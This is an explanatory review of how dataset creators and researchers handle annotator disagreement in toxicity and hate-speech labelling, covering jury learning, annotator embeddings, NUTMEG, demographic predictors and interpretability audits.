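Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but researchers often use a language model to describe those features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard procedure to score each feature's interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a short description. It then receives new texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses its description to predict which are which. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

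Because the same model writes and applies the description, a cultural assumption could pass the test unnoticed. For example, a feature might respond to African American English, whether the text is rude or friendly. A language model that treats the dialect as offensive might call the feature "offensive language". Given ten texts that activate the feature and ten random ones, the model would label the first ten offensive and few of the others, so the wrong description would score close to 100%. Someone who reads the dialect as ordinary speech would do little better than chance with the same description.

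This is also an inference from how the test works. Karvonen and colleagues measured whether descriptions predict activations, not whether people from different cultures would choose the same descriptions. Xu and Jurgens name interpretability methods that account for disagreement as one of the field's open challenges.

The test would catch the imagined error if it also included ten insults in other dialects as comparison texts. The description would wrongly imply that these insults activate the feature, and the score would fall to about 67%. Researchers could also ask annotators from several groups to make the predictions. If one group scored much lower than another with the same description, the description would depend on an interpretation that the two groups do not share.

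## Ways of handling disputed labels

Depending on how they interpret annotator disagreement, dataset creators can write stricter rules, recruit different annotators, or keep every vote and train a model on the disagreement. They can also combine these approaches, but each requires money, labels or personal information that many projects don't have.

### Stricter rules and more training

In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement about hate speech to 94%. Guidelines settle questions in advance, such as whether a veiled insult counts, and training lets annotators practise on corrected examples. But experts can still disagree. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they assessed. Gordon and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement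 over contested questions, such as where harassment begins, would remain even if the tasks were clearer.

Annotators can apply a rule they disagree with, so their labels may not reflect their opinions. High agreement may therefore only mean that everyone has reproduced the guideline author's concept, which is the main objection to guidelines. Dataset creators could test for this by having two teams with different backgrounds write guidelines independently, then giving each set to half of the annotators. Suppose agreement is 94% with either set, but the two sets produce different majority labels on 15% of posts. The labels on those posts depend on who wrote the guidelines, and the creators could publish the posts with both rules. The test would roughly double the cost of writing guidelines, which is already the main expense of using them.

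Dataset creators can also raise an agreement score without resolving annotators' disagreements. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators disagree more on fine-grained rating scales than on yes-or-no questions, so offering fewer answer options makes a dataset look more reliable.

### Choosing who labels

Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating in-group labels as the gold standard for toxicity, although their model improved only slightly more when trained on in-group labels than on out-group labels. Following this recommendation makes recruiting annotators a policy matter, because someone has to decide who belongs to the group.

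In Suvarna and colleagues' ModelCitizens dataset, annotators counted as members of a group if they said they belonged to it. All of them lived in the United States, so the in-group label for a post about Muslims is the judgement of American Muslims. Latino and Mexican people are separate groups in the dataset, which raises the question of whether a Mexican American should count as an insider for posts about Latinos. The researchers chose their eight groups partly because the recruitment platform had enough members of each. Smaller groups may need this kind of representation more and be harder to recruit.

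Three people then have to represent a group that may be divided. If 60% of a group considers a post toxic, the majority of three randomly chosen members will judge it non-toxic 35% of the time. With 15 members, this happens 21% of the time. Some posts also concern two groups. If a gay man criticises what an imam has said about homosexuality, gay and Muslim annotators could both claim to be the in-group, and the recommendation does not rank their claims.

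### A separate output for each annotator

Other methods postpone the choice of which annotators to follow until after training. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a model with a shared part that reads the text and a separate output layer for each annotator. Every label trains the shared part, but each output layer learns only from its own annotator's labels. The model then predicts how each annotator would label a new post.

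They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. To compare it with a standard classifier, they took the majority of its 18 predicted votes. It matched the real majority labels better, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3, and took only 9% longer to train. It scored higher because fewer of its flags were wrong, but it found only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the standard classifier. A moderator who mainly wants to avoid missing hate speech might therefore prefer the standard classifier.

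Disagreement among the predicted votes is also a sign that the model's majority may be wrong. The variance of the votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly, averaged 0.05 when the majority was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. For example, every annotator had labelled "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" as hate, but only 44% of the predicted votes did. A system that sent close votes to a human moderator would have caught this mistake.

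The method needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 each. In the GoEmotions dataset, where some of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 100 comments, the model beat the standard classifier on only two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues removed the 29 annotators with the fewest labels, it did better on four, though the differences were small. If the excluded annotators come disproportionately from one group, removing them also removes some of the disagreement the method is meant to keep.

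### Annotators as vectors

Annotator embeddings need less data. The model learns a vector, a short list of numbers, for each annotator and combines it with its representation of the text. Annotators who label similarly end up with similar vectors, so the model can use what it learns from one to predict another's labels. Xu and Jurgens describe this approach as workable for thousands of annotators with few labels each.

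*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) adds a second vector, the average of the vectors for all the labels a person has given to other items. For someone who called 15 of 20 comments toxic, it is:

0.75 × "toxic" vector + 0.25 × "not toxic" vector

This records how readily someone calls comments toxic, but not which comments. Two people who each flag 15 comments get the same average even if they flag different ones, so the first vector has to capture differences in what they object to.

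*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) tested what the vectors representing individual annotators capture by adding 16 artificial annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who always gave a different one. The vectors of the two groups separated clearly, and those of real annotators also spread out according to how closely each annotator followed the majority. If the vectors mainly measure agreement with the majority, they will not reliably distinguish careless annotators from those with a settled minority reading.

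### One comment before two juries

Jury learning uses annotator vectors to let the person running a classifier choose whose judgement it follows. That person specifies the make-up of a 12-member jury, for example six women and six men, and the system draws matching annotators from the training data. It predicts how each juror would rate a comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) and averages the 12 ratings. It repeats this with 100 randomly drawn juries and takes the median of their averages. If the median is 1 or more, the system labels the comment toxic.

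Suppose a dataset records annotators' religion, and the model predicts that Muslim annotators would rate the mosque comment 1.7 on average and other annotators 0.7. Within each group, the predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The table gives approximate results for two different panels.

| Panel | Typical jury average | Juries that find the comment toxic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
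| 2 Muslims, 10 others | (2 × 1.7 + 10 × 0.7) ÷ 12 = 0.87 | 28 of 100 | Not toxic |
| 6 Muslims, 6 others | (6 × 1.7 + 6 × 0.7) ÷ 12 = 1.20 | 81 of 100 | Toxic |

The annotators' predicted opinions are the same in both rows. The system can also search for the smallest change to a panel that would reverse its verdict. A panel with three Muslim jurors averages 0.95 and one with four averages 1.03, so including a fourth changes the verdict. The averaging rule also affects the result, because three jurors who give a comment the maximum rating can cause it to be labeled toxic even if the other nine rate it 0.

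Gordon and colleagues trained their jury learning system on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators. When predicting individual annotators' ratings of new comments, a standard classifier was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of jury learning that used only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. Group information alone produced about a third of the full version's improvement. Predictions improved most for Black annotators, with the average error falling from 1.12 to 0.65 under the full version.

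Moderators from Discord and Reddit then designed juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries that mirrored the dataset's annotators would have, and they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. That figure probably overstates the effect of the moderators' choices, because jury learning is a different and more accurate model and would have changed some decisions even with a jury that mirrored the dataset. Running such a jury would show how many decisions change because of the model alone.

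*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) automates the choice of panel. Its model predicts which group a text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. It predicted those ratings 22% better than a model that ignored individual annotators. This helps when there are too many posts to choose a panel for each one by hand, but it also means the software always defers to the group it predicts is targeted.

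A jury can include only the groups that a dataset records. The dataset that Gordon and colleagues used records how important religion is to each annotator but apparently not which religion they follow, so nobody could use it to select Muslim jurors. If a dataset recorded more detail, someone might identify an annotator from a rare combination of traits. Gordon and colleagues also warn that people can exclude a group on purpose, and that a platform could blame an unpopular decision on its jury. The jurors are only predictions, so they never discuss the comment, and the people they represent may not know that a model's predictions are counted as their votes.

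### One answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts the error view's mathematics to allow for group differences. It estimates a true label for each group on each item, rather than a single true label per item as in Dawid and Skene's method. It assumes that annotators either give their own group's true label or answer carelessly, and it estimates how often each annotator does each. This produces a cleaned set of labels for each group, which can then be used to train a model.

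In simulations where a fifth of annotators belonged to a minority that sometimes disagreed with everyone else, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels, while older methods missed more of them as disagreement became more common. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes a single true label. Smaller groups need more labels per item, however. Five were enough for 92% accuracy when a group made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%.

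On real data from POPQUORN, Ivey and colleagues found that models trained on the cleaned labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority or individual labels. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. They conclude that the offensiveness ratings do not vary systematically between the groups, which agrees with the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues.

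The main objection to NUTMEG is that it treats disagreement within a group as carelessness. In the earlier example, two of ten annotators read 20 posts differently from the rest. If those two are the only Muslims, NUTMEG can keep their reading as the Muslim label. If they are two of five Muslims and the other three agree with the majority, NUTMEG will probably rate the two as unreliable, just as the older methods do. This problem is realistic, because Black, LGBTQ and female annotators disagreed widely within their own groups about reclaimed slurs.

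Creators could instead group annotators by how they label, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does by clustering those who agree with one another. This requires no personal information and can separate two factions within one religion. But a cluster may consist of people who misread the instructions in the same way.

### Demographic information as a predictor

Jury learning and NUTMEG are more useful if knowing someone's group helps to predict their labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 US annotators, to test whether it does. They fine-tuned a language model on the texts alone, then added each annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

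When the model had been trained on other labels from the same annotators, demographic information improved its predictions slightly, and the annotators' identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the identification numbers alone. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographic information barely helped.

The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people with a unique profile. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those four facts identify her uniquely, and the model can learn her individual labeling habits. Profiles that many annotators shared showed no consistent gain. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that the model had learned little about how demographics relate to labels.

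In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier studies looked at too few traits at once. Their model turns an annotator's full profile, including politics and sexuality, into a vector, and training brings annotators' vectors closer together when they label the same text the same way. The table compares the model's F1 scores with those of a text-only model, using three systems to represent the text.

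| Text representation | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profile | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The first row gives the paper's main results. The other rows suggest that most of the large gain in that row came from comparing against an unusually weak text-only model. With BERT or RoBERTa, profiles added about 0.01 for hate speech, which is within the variation between training runs, and about 0.03 for toxicity.

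The gains could also come from the model learning individual annotators' habits. Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text, so almost every annotator in the hate speech test had also appeared in training, and a more detailed profile is more likely to match only one person. In the toxicity data, the published counts imply that about a third of the test annotators were new. Scoring the predictions for those annotators separately would show whether the remaining 0.03 reflects their backgrounds.

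Wang and colleagues (2026) found that demographics had only small effects on offensiveness labels. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same text, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. In their trained models, much as in their prompted ones, demographic information did not improve predictions of individual labels, but it raised the correlation between predicted and actual average ratings of each text from 0.47 to as much as 0.52. For averages within a single group, the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.30.

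Demographic information may slightly improve an estimate of what a large, mixed panel would decide, but it is a poor substitute for labels from the people themselves. The weak results of persona prompting also suggest this. A model meant to represent Muslim readers needs labels from a good number of Muslim annotators, with enough from each to learn how they differ.

### Remedies for explanations and audits

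Researchers have done much less to account for annotators' disagreement when explaining models. Xu and Jurgens note that most methods for explaining language models assume a single label, and that researchers rarely check the methods built for several annotators against the annotators' behaviour.

The simplest way to handle disputed labels is to document who labelled the data. Some dataset creators already do this, and POPQUORN, DICES and D3CODE could all serve as text probe datasets with known annotators. Annotator details are easy to record for a new dataset but often impossible to reconstruct for an old one. Documenting them doesn't correct a skewed concept vector, but it lets the auditor write "toxic according to 104 Americans" instead of "toxic", so readers can judge how far the finding applies.

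A second practice is to compute a separate concept vector for each group of annotators. Göpfert and colleagues did this for clusters of film raters, but doing it for recorded identity groups to audit a toxicity model appears to have only been proposed so far.

Auditors could also report the spread of results across annotators. They already repeat TCAV with different random counterexamples, and Nejadgholi and colleagues varied the words that defined their concept. Varying the annotators is the missing step, and it too seems to be untested. The earlier example of a news site's ranking model shows what it could reveal. With pool A's labels, the TCAV score for toxicity was 1, and with pool B's it was 0. If an auditor mixes the pools and counts every label separately, with a share w from pool B, a step along the resulting vector changes the ranking score by

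0.3 − 0.48w

The score is positive until pool B supplies about 63% of the labels. An auditor with equal numbers from each pool would report a score of 1 without knowing that a moderately different mix would make the score negative. Publishing the tipping point would serve the same purpose in an audit as searching for a reversed verdict does in jury learning.

The fourth practice, tried on a small scale, is to model annotators' own reasons for their labels. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) uses the VariErr NLI dataset, in which four annotators explained their labels for pairs of sentences. The system predicts each annotator's label and then writes an explanation in that person's style. In the better of two versions, the explanation generator receives the label model's internal representation of the annotator and the text.

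Sarumi and colleagues report an F1 score of 93.9 for labels, compared with 70.5 for an earlier model without explanations. Learning to explain probably did not cause so large a gain, because the label model stayed fixed while the explanation model trained. Other differences from the earlier model may explain it. The generated explanations were only moderately close in meaning to the annotators' own, with an average similarity of 53 out of 100. The test covered 50 sentence pairs, and three of the four annotators were Chinese master's students, so it cannot show how reasons differ between cultures.

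Annotators' reasons could still be useful in a toxicity audit. Two annotators might both call the mosque comment toxic, one because it is rude and the other because it treats a reader as a spokesperson for a religion. If they had recorded their reasons, an auditor could build one vector for rudeness and another for religious stereotyping, and test the model for each. Nobody appears to have tried this, and collecting labels would take longer because annotators would have to write or choose a reason for each one.

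### Who decides

A moderation system must either leave a comment up or take it down. Platforms can make this choice less uniform by letting readers set their own filters, and Davani and colleagues suggest that one model could adjust its predictions to the values of different places. But a platform that removes some posts for everyone still has to make a single decision about each one, and someone has to choose which values the model uses for each place.

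Keeping the majority vote is also a choice. Munir and colleagues write that it typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. Most measured gaps between groups are small, so this claim describes who votes better than it describes the resulting labels. Who votes still matters, because it determines which groups hold power over the labels. In the dataset behind jury learning, a jury that mirrored the annotators would be 74% White, and nobody had chosen that proportion for its fairness.

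Better measurement will not settle what the proportion should be. Xu and Jurgens observe that researchers in this field test how well a model matches different groups without specifying what would count as fair. One possible standard is to match every group equally well over many posts. Another is to give more weight to the people a post is about, because they bear most of the harm if it stays up. A third is to give more weight to avoiding wrongful removal, which harms the author. These standards can require different decisions about the same comment, even when everybody agrees on how each group would label it.

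Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected challenge it, as lawyers in American courts can object to the removal of a juror. The organisation would still be responsible for choosing the make-up. In the example, an organisation that reserves three seats for Muslims instead of four has decided to leave the mosque comment up.
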